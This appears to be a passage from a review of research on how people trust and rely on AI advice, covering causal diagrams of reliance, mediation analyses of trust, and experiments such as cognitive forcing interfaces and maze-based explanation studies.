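The diagram has nodes for the outcome, the AI's prediction, and whether that prediction is correct, and separate nodes for the person's beliefs about each. For example, someone judging a defendant may believe that the defendant will be re-arrested, that the AI will predict otherwise, and that the AI will therefore be wrong. The diagram also has a node for intuition, meaning whatever the person already knows or assumes about the task, rightly or wrongly, such as that older people are less likely to reoffend.

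In causal diagrams, the "do" operator represents an intervention that sets a variable to a chosen value. Chacha Chen and her co-authors added a "show" operator, which represents revealing a fact to the person making the decision. Showing the AI's answer makes the person's belief about that answer correct, whatever they would otherwise have guessed. In the diagram, this adds an arrow from the AI's answer to the person's belief about it and removes every other arrow into that belief.

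In some tasks people already know the true rule, as when they sort articles by topic. Once they see the AI's answer they can tell whether it is wrong, so an explanation of that answer has nothing to add. The harder tasks are those where people don't know the true rule, such as spotting fake reviews or predicting re-arrest. For these, Chacha Chen and colleagues proved that an explanation can teach a person without relevant intuition about the model's rule, but not about the task or the model's errors. The argument runs as follows:

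1. A program computes the explanation from the AI model and the case, without consulting the right answer.
2. If the AI's answer is hidden, the explanation is evidence about it, because both come from the same model. The person's understanding of the model's rule can therefore improve.
3. If the AI's answer is visible, the explanation could only be informative about the right answer through the model. But the proof assumes that the AI's answer is already the best guess the model can provide, so the explanation adds nothing.
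4. An error is a mismatch between the AI's answer and the right one. On a yes-or-no question, a person who sees the AI's answer and learns that it is wrong also knows the right answer. An explanation that revealed errors would therefore reveal right answers too, which step 3 rules out.

Such a person can do no better than follow the AI every time, so complementary performance is impossible. The paper's example is an alien who knows no human language and sorts articles by topic. If the explanation highlights the word "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of symbols with the sports category, but still can't judge whether the article is about sport.

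Intuition makes an explanation useful by giving people something to compare it with. They may notice that the model used irrelevant information, or relevant information in the wrong direction, for example by treating more education as a sign of future crime. The comparison only helps if the intuition is right. In one set of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" was a useful clue that a review was fake, partly because people inventing a stay there tended to name the city instead of a particular street or neighbourhood. A reader who thought the highlighted word was irrelevant and rejected the AI's answer for that reason would often have been wrong.

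The proof limits what an ideal reasoner could learn from an explanation of a single case, so it doesn't predict how real people will behave. It also doesn't rule out explanations that include information about the truth. Chacha Chen and her co-authors suggest telling people how accurate the model is when it relies on a particular word. Similarly, a confidence score of 60% is a useful warning only to someone who knows how often answers with that score are right. Explanations did reduce overreliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, but this is compatible with the proof because people already know what counts as a valid path through a maze.

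### Experiments on intuition

To test the role of intuition, Chacha Chen and her co-authors asked 242 people to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, given only their age and education. Each profile described someone who was either in their twenties with a master's degree or in their late forties and had only finished middle school. The researchers invented the AI's predictions and explanations to control how well they matched common intuitions. For 106 participants, they replaced the labels "age" and "education" with "feature A" and "feature B", which removed most of the basis for intuition.

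The participants with anonymous labels agreed with the AI 71% of the time, compared with 54% for the other 136. Seventy of the 136 had said beforehand that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. Their agreement varied widely with what the AI predicted and which feature the explanation highlighted:

| AI's prediction | Highlighted feature | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|
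| Higher income for the better educated | Education | 91% |
| Higher income for the better educated | Age | 84% |
| Higher income for the less educated | Age | 25% |
| Higher income for the less educated | Education | 22% |

Only the first two rows isolate the effect of the explanation, because they differ only in the explanation. The gap of seven percentage points was statistically significant but amounts to 10 answers out of 140. The much larger drop to 25% and 22% is not evidence about explanations, because these participants would probably have disagreed with such predictions even without an explanation. The researchers used their diagram to identify this problem.

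The comparison between 71% and 54% also depends on the choice of predictions, half of which contradicted the common intuition. When the prediction matched their intuition, the 70 participants agreed 87% of the time, more than the group with anonymous labels did overall. Intuition therefore made people more selective, and whether it lowered their agreement depended on what the AI predicted. Because the predictions were invented, the experiment couldn't test whether this selectivity made people more accurate.

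A later study, *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Valerie Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), used a real AI and asked 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning, to think aloud. Half predicted incomes from census data, and half guessed people's professions from short biographies. Each participant judged 16 cases alone and then judged them again with the AI's predictions, 6 of which were wrong. For eight cases, they saw which features had influenced the AI most. For each of the other eight, they saw two similar cases from the AI's training data, each with the AI's prediction and the right answer.

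Participants overrode the AI in three ways:

strong view of the answer → disagreement with the AI → override

view of which features matter → doubt about the explanation → override

view of the AI's limits → doubt about the prediction → override

One participant, for example, ignored the AI's prediction about a truck driver because they knew that truck drivers can earn good money. People who had no strong view of the answer tended to study the explanation and accept the prediction if they found nothing wrong with it. Chacha Chen and colleagues had left open whether people first decide that the AI is wrong and then change their answer, or first settle on an answer and so conclude that the AI is wrong. These accounts suggest that both happen.

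Showing the influential features made participants no more accurate than they had been alone, and it increased overreliance. Showing similar cases reduced overreliance and produced complementary performance. Copying the right answer from the most similar case would have scored only 63% on incomes and 60% on professions, so participants must have done more than copy. Valerie Chen and colleagues found that highlighted words drew people's attention away from the rest of a biography before they had formed their own view, whereas the similar cases were easier to set aside until later. The theorem suggests that the similar cases also helped because they came with right answers, which give information about the task and the model's errors, while lists of influential features come from the model alone.

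The evidence for this contrast is limited. The sample was small, and thinking aloud may have made participants more careful than usual. No participant saw the AI's predictions without an explanation, so the study can compare the two kinds of explanation but can't separate the effect of either from the effect of the prediction.

### When the AI predicts a stand-in

So far the right answer has been taken as known. In practice the AI often learns to predict a proxy, something recorded in the data that stands in for what the decision-maker cares about. A hospital may want to find the patients with the greatest medical need, for example, but have an AI that predicts the cost of their care. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, drew a causal diagram of this situation. In simplified form:

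recorded facts → AI's prediction → decision

recorded facts and other information → person's judgment → decision

decision → real outcome → recorded outcome

The "other information" is whatever the person knows but the AI doesn't, such as what a social worker heard on the phone. The decision can also affect the recorded outcome directly, since enrolling a patient in a treatment programme costs money whether or not it improves their health. Guerdan and colleagues used the diagram to separate five sources of bias:

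- **Measurement error:** the recorded outcome differs systematically from the real one. Re-arrest, for instance, is not the same as reoffending.
- **Intervention effects:** earlier decisions changed the outcomes in the data. A struggling student who passed because of tutoring looks as if they were never at risk.
- **Selective labels:** the outcome is known only after some decisions. Courts never learn whether a defendant they detained would have been re-arrested if released.
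- **Selection bias:** earlier decision-makers treated some groups differently, so the data contain too many or too few outcomes from those groups.
- **Confounding:** something missing from the data influenced both the earlier decisions and the outcomes.

Measurement error can occur in any task. The other four arise only when the decision affects the outcome, as it usually does in courts and hospitals but not when people count objects in a picture.

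All five make it harder to say whether someone was wrong to reject advice. Suppose an AI rates 20 patients as low-need because it expects their care to be cheap, and a doctor overrides it for all 20. Care turns out to be cheap for 15 of them, so a researcher who measured need by cost would record 15 cases of underreliance. But if 10 of the 15 were seriously ill and had trouble getting care, only 5 of the overrides were mistakes. The researcher may also count a good override as an error if early treatment kept costs low by preventing an expensive emergency.

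The measures by Schemmer, Guo and their colleagues share the weakness of taking the right answer as given. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on AI-assisted decisions. In 66 of them, the researchers assumed that the proxy the AI predicted was the real outcome, that the person and the AI had the same information, and that decisions did not affect outcomes. None of the 72 varied the effect of decisions on outcomes. Guerdan and colleagues also found no experiment that distinguished underreliance from justified scepticism about an AI that predicts a poor proxy. An organisation that doesn't make this distinction may press its staff to follow predictions they have good reason to doubt.

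### Testing a single arrow

Even an accurate prediction of the right outcome may be only one consideration among several. A judge deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial must weigh the risk of re-arrest or a missed court date against the defendant's liberty. Supporters of risk scores generally assume that a score improves the judge's estimate of risk and leaves this weighing alone. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested that assumption as the absence of one arrow:

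facts of the case and risk score → perceived risk → decision ← other considerations

risk score ⇢ weight given to perceived risk

The researchers wanted to test whether the dashed arrow exists. Comparing decisions with and without the score can't show this, because the score would change decisions even if it only changed people's estimates of risk. The researchers needed to know how risky each case seemed to the people deciding it, but asking them would have drawn their attention to risk, which was the effect under study.

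Green and Chen therefore used separate groups. They recruited 2,140 members of the public online and assigned about half to pretrial detention and half to government loans for home improvement. Within each setting, some participants saw a risk score and others did not. Three-quarters of participants made 30 yes-or-no decisions each, and the rest estimated the risk in 40 cases. The average estimate for a case, among people who had the same access to the score, served as the perceived risk for those deciding it. The researchers then fitted this equation:

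log-odds of detention = a + b × perceived risk + c × score shown + d × perceived risk × score shown

"Score shown" is 1 for people who saw the score and 0 for everyone else. If the dashed arrow is absent, c and d should both be zero, because people who perceive the same risk should decide alike whether or not they saw a score. This is a vanishing association of the kind described above. It did not vanish in either setting. The fitted equations give these probabilities:

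| Decision | Perceived risk | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detain the defendant | 30% | 28% | 22% |
| Detain the defendant | 60% | 70% | 79% |
| Reject the loan | 30% | 9% | 19% |

In the pretrial setting, the score made people more sensitive to risk. Each extra 10 percentage points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. In the loan setting, the score roughly doubled the odds of rejection at any given level of perceived risk.

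In the loan setting, the score lowered the average estimate of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3% and made the estimates more accurate, but the rejection rate barely changed, from 22.1% to 23.1%. In Green and Chen's simulations, the rejection rate would have fallen to 14.9% if the score had changed only people's estimates and not how they weighed risk in their decisions. In the pretrial simulations, the change in how people weighed risk widened the gap between detention rates for Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

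The test assumes that the participants who made decisions perceived the same risks as those who estimated them. The estimators earned a bonus for accuracy and may have paid more attention to the score. If the participants deciding on loans largely ignored it, their perceived risk would have stayed high, and an unchanged rejection rate would look like greater caution. The participants were also not judges or loan officers. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on real pretrial and sentencing decisions.

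### How good predictions can mislead a rational person

In Green and Chen's diagram, the score affects the estimate of risk and perhaps the weight given to it. A prediction can also change what people believe about the actions open to them. Suppose an AI predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. If the patients in its training data received little treatment, aggressive treatment might extend this patient's life. If they received the most aggressive treatment available, the better choice may be to keep the patient comfortable. Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026), in *2-Step Agent*, built a mathematical model of a doctor who reasons in this way. The doctor first uses the prediction to revise their beliefs about past patients and the effect of treatment, and then chooses the treatment that those beliefs favour:

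prediction and beliefs about the training data → believed effect of treatment → decision → outcome

A small example from the paper shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that

outcome = health + effect × dose + chance variation

where higher outcomes are better and dose means the amount above or below a standard dose. In reality the effect is +1, and past patients received 1 unit more than the standard dose on average. An AI that sees only a patient's health will learn to predict health + 1, and its predictions will be right on average.

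A new patient has a health score of 1, so the AI predicts an outcome of 2. Before seeing the prediction, the doctor thought the treatment's effect was probably about +1 per unit and planned to give an extra unit. But the doctor wrongly believes that past patients received 1 unit less than the standard dose. To the doctor, the prediction therefore implies that 2 = 1 + effect × (−1), so the effect must be −1. The doctor concludes that the treatment is harmful and gives the standard dose. The patient's expected outcome is 1 instead of the 2 expected under the original plan.

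A more accurate AI would not help, because it would make the same predictions if the treatment really were harmful and past patients had received less of it. Better reasoning would not help either, since the doctor made no mistake in drawing the conclusion. Telling the doctor what dose past patients received would solve the problem, because 2 = 1 + effect × 1 gives the correct effect of +1. Standard measures of reliance would not detect the failure, because the doctor believed an accurate prediction, which is neither overreliance nor underreliance in the usual sense.

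Nyberg and colleagues then simulated doctors choosing between two doses with help from an AI trained on 1,000 past patients, and gave the doctors one false belief at a time. The AI's prediction corrected a false belief about the effect of treatment and improved outcomes, but when the doctor was wrong about how past patients had been treated, the prediction could make outcomes worse than having no AI. The researchers suggest asking future users what they believe about the training data, simulating their decisions, and training those whose beliefs would lead to harm. This would work only if real people revise their beliefs roughly as the simulated doctors do, which the simulations did not test.

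### What the diagrams leave out

These diagrams describe a single decision. Chacha Chen and her co-authors hold people's understanding fixed, Guerdan and colleagues exclude feedback over time, and Nyberg and colleagues model one prediction. Yet trust and reliance form a loop, as Lee and See argued, and a standard causal diagram can't contain loops. Researchers can represent this loop by drawing each variable once for every point in time, so that trust on Monday affects reliance on Monday, which affects trust on Tuesday. They then need data from each of those points to test these effects.

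An arrow in a causal diagram doesn't show how an effect differs between people. In the income experiment, only 70 of the 136 participants who saw the real labels held both expected intuitions. An explanation that fits some people's intuitions and contradicts others' could make the first group rely on the AI more and the second group less. The average effect might then be close to zero, and a researcher who looked only at the average might wrongly leave out the arrow.

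An arrow also doesn't show the size or shape of an effect. Green and Chen found the same arrow in both settings, but the effect took a different form in each, and they don't know why. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded risk scores in the middle of the range but paid attention to extreme ones. An arrow from score to decision would be correct here, but a designer relying on it could easily make the mistake of expecting, for example, a change from 9 to 10 on a 20-point scale to affect decisions.

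## Questionnaire studies of trust and reliance

A path model assigns a number to each arrow in a causal diagram. Researchers measure every variable in the diagram, often by questionnaire, and estimate how much one changes when another increases by one unit. A structural equation model also treats several questionnaire items as signs of one underlying variable. For example, agreeing that an AI gives good advice and agreeing that it is truthful might both be signs of trust. Researchers often use these models to ask whether a design changes reliance by changing trust.

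### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose researchers randomly give half their participants a new interface, ask everyone how much they trust the AI, and record how much of its advice they accept. They then fit two equations:

trust = constant + a × new interface + chance variation

reliance = constant + c × new interface + b × trust + chance variation

"New interface" is 1 for people who have it and 0 for everyone else. The number a is the average change in trust that the interface produces. The number b is the difference in reliance between people who have the same interface but differ by one point in trust. Any difference between the interfaces that remains among people with equal trust is c. The effect of the interface then splits in two:

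total effect = direct effect + indirect effect = c + (a × b)

If the new interface raises trust by half a point (a), each point of trust is associated with 8 percentage points more acceptance (b), and the direct effect (c) is 2 percentage points, then the indirect effect is 4 percentage points and the total is 6. The researchers would report that two-thirds of the effect runs through trust. To judge the uncertainty, they usually draw thousands of random samples from their participants, allowing repeats, and recompute a × b in each. If the middle 95% of the results excludes zero, they report mediation.

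### What randomising the interface does not secure

Because the study used random assignment, a and the total effect estimate causal effects. Nobody assigned the participants a level of trust, so b estimates a causal effect only if nothing unmeasured causes both trust and reliance.

Imagine 200 people using the same interface. Half are deferential by temperament, which makes them more likely to report high trust and also more likely to accept advice. Trust itself has no effect on anyone:

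| Type of person | Reported trust | People | Advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferential | High | 80 | 70% |
| Deferential | Low | 20 | 70% |
| Other | High | 20 | 30% |
| Other | Low | 80 | 30% |

The 100 high-trust people accept 62% of the advice on average, and the 100 low-trust people accept 38%. Increasing the low-trust group's trust would leave its acceptance at 38%, though a researcher who had not measured deference might expect it to rise to 62%.

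A mediation analysis can turn this gap into a false finding about a design. Suppose another 200 people, with the same mix of temperaments, get a friendlier interface. With it, 90 of the deferential people and 30 of the others report high trust, but nobody's decisions change. The share with high trust has risen by 10 percentage points, and b, estimated from both groups together, is about 24.5 points, so the indirect effect is +2.4 points. Because the total effect is zero, the direct effect must be −2.4 points. The researchers would wrongly conclude that friendliness raised reliance through trust and lowered it by some other route, and a larger sample would only make them more confident in that conclusion.

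The causal interpretation also assumes that trust affects reliance and not the reverse. The interface must not change something else, such as how long people spend reading, that affects both trust and reliance. A one-point increase in trust must also have the same effect on reliance under both interfaces, or a × b is the wrong formula.

A model's good fit to the data, which researchers often report, does not test most of these assumptions. In the three-variable model above, reversing the arrow between trust and reliance leaves the fit unchanged.

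### When the AI misstates its confidence

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs. Participants chose one of three cities, saw the AI's suggestion and its percentage confidence, and chose again. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

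People working with the calibrated AI improved their accuracy by 11.9 percentage points after seeing its suggestions, compared with 7.2 points for the overconfident AI and 6.5 for the underconfident one. The researchers split the loss from overconfidence as follows:

| Path from overconfidence to accuracy | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Through adopting wrong advice | −6.2 |
| Through adopting more advice overall | +2.9 |
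| Direct | −1.3 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Total | −4.7 |

The researchers describe this as full mediation, but the AI's stated confidence can hardly affect final accuracy except by changing which suggestions people adopt. The analysis therefore mostly breaks the effect on accuracy into its parts and reveals little about psychology. It is still useful to a designer because it shows that the loss in accuracy comes from people adopting wrong advice.

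Trust was not one of the mediators. Participants rated their trust before the main task, and the three groups' averages fell between 4.9 and 5.2, with no significant differences. Yet they adopted 40% of the underconfident AI's advice, 57% of the calibrated AI's and 70% of the overconfident AI's. Few participants noticed anything wrong with the confidence scores. They seem to have trusted the three systems about equally and followed the displayed scores.

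### A warm chatbot that argues with experts

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, directly tested trust as a mediator. The 407 UK participants read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside to cover the project's risks. Participants approved or rejected this budget, talked to a chatbot that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and then decided again. The chatbot had the same arguments for everyone, but the researchers randomly varied whether it was warm (with greetings, praise and emojis) and whether it explained its arguments through the participant's work, studies or hobbies, which they call contextualisation.

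They measured persuasion as the fall in people's confidence in the experts, and reliance as the decision to reject the budget, taking the first decision into account. The table gives the effect of adding one feature to a plain chatbot, in standardised units:

| Feature added | Outcome | Through trust | Direct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Persuasion | −0.007 | −0.150 | −0.157 |
| Contextualisation | Persuasion | −0.006 | −0.148 | −0.154 |
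| Warmth | Reliance | −0.012 | −0.042 | −0.054 |
| Contextualisation | Reliance | −0.026 | −0.011 | −0.036 |

Each feature alone made the chatbot less persuasive, by about 7 points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. Trust mediated almost none of this effect. Neither feature detectably changed reliance. In every group, 54% to 60% of participants who had first approved the budget later rejected it.

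The analysis found no mediation because neither feature detectably changed trust. This result is more reliable than a positive finding would have been, because it rests on the effect of the features on trust, and the features were randomly assigned. A trait like deference can bias the estimated effect of trust on reliance, but random assignment keeps it from biasing the estimated effect of warmth on trust. The study could still have missed a small effect of warmth.

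People who rated the chatbot as more competent were also more likely to follow it (0.21). That estimate has no such protection, and participants rated their trust only after deciding, which was also a weakness of the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues. Yazan and colleagues therefore say that their figures do not establish that trust is a mechanism. They also found that people who said they were more familiar with AI trusted the chatbot's competence less but relied on it more.

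### Perceived intelligence and choosing a partner

*User Reliance on AI Support for Collaborative Partner Selection* (Matej Hrkalovic, Dudzik and colleagues, 2026) did find mediation. The researchers asked 397 people to describe an ideal partner for two tasks by dividing 100 points among sociability, attractiveness, trustworthiness and competence. One task was a money game that depended on trust, and the other involved solving problems together. After a first attempt, participants saw one of three kinds of AI support: a recommended division of the points, a recommended division with an explanation, or a "knowledge nudge", which described the traits that matter for the task without giving numbers. They then rated the AI and revised their profile.

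The researchers treated these as three steps towards richer support. They estimated the following effects on reliance:

| Effect of richer support on reliance | Trust game | Problem-solving |
|---|---|---|
| Through the AI's perceived intelligence | +0.11 | +0.11 |
| Through its perceived social ability | −0.07 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Total | +0.06 (not significant) | +0.19 |

In the trust game, richer support made the AI seem both more intelligent and more socially able, and people who saw it as socially able relied on it less. Matej Hrkalovic and colleagues suggest that the effects through perceived intelligence and perceived social ability largely cancelled out, which would explain the small total effect on reliance. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) describes a similar pattern in financial advice. People rated advice written like an online community post higher than AI-style advice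 on message and safety but lower on the source's knowledge, and they trusted the two about equally.

The participants rated the AI before revising their profiles, so their final decisions cannot have shaped the ratings. But the ratings and decisions could still share a cause, because someone who likes AI in general may both think it clever and follow it. The researchers measured attitudes to AI and willingness to take advice, and confirmed that the three groups were similar on average. Differences in these traits are therefore unlikely to explain differences between the kinds of support. Within a group, though, an enthusiast could still score higher than a sceptic on both perceived intelligence and reliance.

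The total effect has a separate weakness because the researchers measured reliance differently for the nudge. The bare recommendation and the explanation both gave numbers, so people counted as relying on the AI if their final profile was close enough to its recommendation. The nudge had no numbers, so the researchers checked whether the profile ranked the traits as the nudge implied. In the problem-solving task, reliance was 27% with a bare recommendation, 33% with an explanation and 44% with a nudge, so the largest increase coincides with the change in measure.

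The researchers also removed two variables from their model. They first removed trust, because it correlated so closely with perceived intelligence (0.92 in one task and 0.94 in the other) that they could not treat the two as distinct. The mediator they call perceived intelligence might therefore equally well be trust. They later removed people's sense of autonomy to improve the original model's poor fit.

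### How closely reported trust tracks behaviour

People who report more trust in automation rely on it only slightly more, which is some evidence against trust being the main cause of reliance. Patton averaged 25 correlations between trust and reliance from earlier research on automation, weighting them by sample size, and found a mean of 0.15. A correlation of that size means that differences in trust account for about 2% of the variation in reliance. The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from a study of six people. Trust was more closely related to monitoring, with a correlation of −0.31 in the studies that tracked eye movements. People who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less, as Lee had also found.

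The published version of this review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), found that when experimenters made automation more reliable, average trust ratings rose twice as fast as average dependence. A designer who used trust ratings to measure an improvement would therefore overestimate the change in behaviour.

Studies of AI advice have found weak to moderate correlations between reported trust and reliance. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) had 298 people predict which students would drop out of university, with advice from an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. Reported trust had a correlation of 0.25 both with how often people agreed with the AI and with how often they switched to its answer. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that trust explained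 5.8% of the variation in how much weight dermatologists gave to advice. Those who trusted the system more were more likely to switch to its advice when it was correct, but less likely to keep a right answer when the system was wrong. *Show me the evidence* found a stronger correlation of 0.425 among fact-checkers, or 18% of the variation.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports much higher correlations, from 0.80 to 0.95, between trust and the switching rate. The researchers grouped all decisions by the user's last reported level of trust and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the variation between people. In the example with deferential people, the correlation between trust and acceptance is 0.24 across single decisions, 0.6 across people's acceptance rates and 1 across the averages for high and low trust (with only two averages, the correlation is bound to be perfect). Trust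 can therefore be a poor predictor of what any one person will do even when the correlation between averages is near 1.

The trust people report sometimes does not match their behaviour. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that participants who had received feedback on an unhelpful assistant's answers rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7 but still followed it on 61% of the final trials. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, asking people to answer before seeing the advice made them more likely to accept wrong advice, but had no overall effect on the trust they reported. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that neither AI nor human advice changed what people did when money was at stake.

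Surveys that ask only about intentions cannot detect such gaps. For instance, the path model in *Psychological determinants of trust and reliance on automated decision-support systems* runs from trust to the intention to rely on a system. The same questionnaire measures both, so people who tend to give high ratings may score high on each.

### What a weak correlation leaves open

Confounders can hide an effect, so these weak correlations don't prove that trust has little influence on reliance. In the student drop-out study, people who said they knew more about universities reported more trust in the AI but did not rely on it more. Perhaps their knowledge also made them surer of their own answers, which would have reduced their reliance and offset any effect of trust.

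The correlation also depends on what the questionnaire measures. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, concluded that two scales designed to measure trust in automation capture different things. Two studies of "trust" may therefore disagree because they measured different attitudes.

The opposite problem arises when questions about supposedly different beliefs get very similar answers. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 15 AI assessments of skin lesions to 418 people in the UK. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. Trust correlated 0.93 with trustworthiness and 0.87 with estimated accuracy, and trustworthiness correlated 0.91 with estimated accuracy.

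Overlap on this scale makes separate arrows nearly impossible to estimate. When two causes in a path model have a correlation of r, the uncertainty in each one's estimated effect grows by a factor of

1 ÷ √(1 − r²)

At 0.93 the factor is 2.7, so a study would need about seven times as many people to reach the same precision. The overlap also makes it harder to separate the trust and belief-updating explanations. If people give nearly the same answer about trust as about accuracy, a questionnaire can't show whether trust or perceived accuracy drives their decisions.

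### The case for path models

Path models require few resources and can help researchers decide what to test next. The idea that a socially skilled AI might discourage people from relying on it came from a path model, and an experiment could test it by varying the AI's social manner while keeping its advice the same. Path models can also provide evidence against a proposed mechanism, as in the chatbot study, where warmth did not change trust.

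*Adjust for Trust* links each decision to the trust a user reported after the previous one, and Matej Hrkalovic and her co-authors measured perceptions before the final choice. This order rules out the possibility that the decision changed the rating, but it doesn't remove deference as a confounder, because deferential people are deferential at both moments. Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026) also point out that answering a questionnaire can influence what people do next, including how much they depend on an AI. Researchers can check for this by giving the questionnaire to only a random half of their participants.

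### How strong would a confounder have to be?

Sensitivity analysis doesn't remove the assumption about confounders, but it shows how badly the assumption would have to fail. For a trait that people either have or lack, the false gap between high-trust and low-trust people is

difference in the share with the trait × difference the trait makes to acceptance

In the example, 80% of high-trust people are deferential compared with 20% of low-trust people, and deference adds 40 percentage points to acceptance. Multiplying the difference in deference by its effect gives 0.6 × 40 = 24 points, the entire gap in acceptance. If deference added only 20 points, it would explain at most 20 of those 24 points, even if every high-trust person and no low-trust person were deferential. The rest would have to come from something else, possibly trust.

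A similar rule holds for correlations. If trust had no effect, a single trait would produce a correlation between trust and reliance equal to the trait's correlation with trust times its correlation with reliance. A trait that correlated 0.5 with each would account for the entire correlation of 0.25 that Spillner and colleagues found. Whether such a trait exists is a matter of judgment, but researchers can use the calculation to decide what to measure and how strong an association to look for.

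### Changing the mediator itself

A stronger test is to change trust through a separate random assignment and see whether reliance changes too. It is difficult to do this without also changing something else that affects reliance. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and gave them feedback on its answers. Compared with the first experiment, trust in the overconfident AI's overall ability fell from 5.2 to 4.2, and people adopted less of its wrong advice. They also rejected more of its right advice, and their results did not improve. These changes would be expected if trust affects reliance. But the participants had also learned how to interpret the confidence scores, which could have changed their decisions regardless of how they felt about the AI.

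A cleaner design might give everyone the same advice and the same facts about its accuracy, and randomly vary only an endorsement from a respected organisation. Even then, researchers could not simply multiply an interface's average effect on trust by the average effect of trust on reliance to estimate how much the interface changes reliance through trust. Suppose a new interface raises trust by one point in half of users, whose reliance doesn't depend on trust. In the other half, it leaves trust unchanged, but each point of trust raises acceptance of advice by 10 percentage points. Multiplying the average effects, half a point of trust and 5 percentage points per point of trust, gives 2.5 percentage points, even though the interface changes nobody's reliance through trust.

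A designer choosing between two finished interfaces can avoid these problems by randomly assigning people to one or the other and comparing their decisions. This gives the total effect without any claim about trust. The effect of trust on reliance matters when the designer wants to predict the results of an untested interface from its expected effect on people's trust in the AI.

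## Experiments that change the effort of checking AI advice

Random assignment can establish that a change to an interface altered people's decisions, but not how. A series of experiments can narrow down the possible explanations if each one varies a different factor in a proposed explanation, because any rival explanation then has to account for all the results.

### Making people think before they accept

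Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested interfaces that interrupt quick acceptance of advice. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI gave correct suggestions for three-quarters of the meals. For the rest, it suggested replacing an ingredient that was not the main source of carbohydrates.

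Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The other three were cognitive forcing designs:

- **On demand:** people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- **Update:** people answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared 30 seconds later.

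Each participant worked under two conditions drawn at random from nine, which included working without AI and three exploratory designs that the paper leaves out. The table shows how people did at choosing which ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
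| Chose correctly across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed and stayed well below the AI's 75%. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. For the complete decision, which included choosing the best replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

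People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also rated them slightly lower on trust and on wanting to use the system, but these differences were not significant. The finding that people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least comes from correlations between ratings and performance. Those correlations may partly reflect differences between people rather than between designs, since someone who distrusts AI will tend to reject its wrong suggestions under any design.

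Buçinca and colleagues also split participants at the median of "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. In the upper half, forcing reduced the rate of following wrong suggestions from 77% to 57%. In the lower half, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. The evidence is weak for the researchers' conclusion that forcing mostly benefits people who enjoy thinking, because they tested each half separately and not whether the two effects differed. The halves also improved by similar amounts at choosing the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

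### Making the check cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues designed their maze experiments to test the effort explanation, that people check advice when the expected gain is worth the effort. Participants decided which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. People working alone in pilot studies were about as accurate. The AI's main form of explanation was its route, highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

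The five studies involved 731 people in total, some of whose data the researchers used more than once:

| Study | People | What varied | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size, and whether people saw the highlighted route | The route reduces overreliance on medium and hard mazes but not on easy ones | It did so only on hard mazes |
| 2 | 340 (170 from Study 1) | Route highlighted or written out as directions | Less overreliance with the highlighted route | Supported on medium and hard mazes |
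| 3 | 286 (255 from Studies 1 and 2) | How obvious the display made the AI's errors | None (exploratory) | No overreliance with the most obvious display |
| 4 | 114 | 1 cent or 50 cents per right answer | Less overreliance with higher pay | Supported |
| 5 | 76 | Maze size, or highlighted against written route | People give up more pay for explanations that save more effort | Supported |

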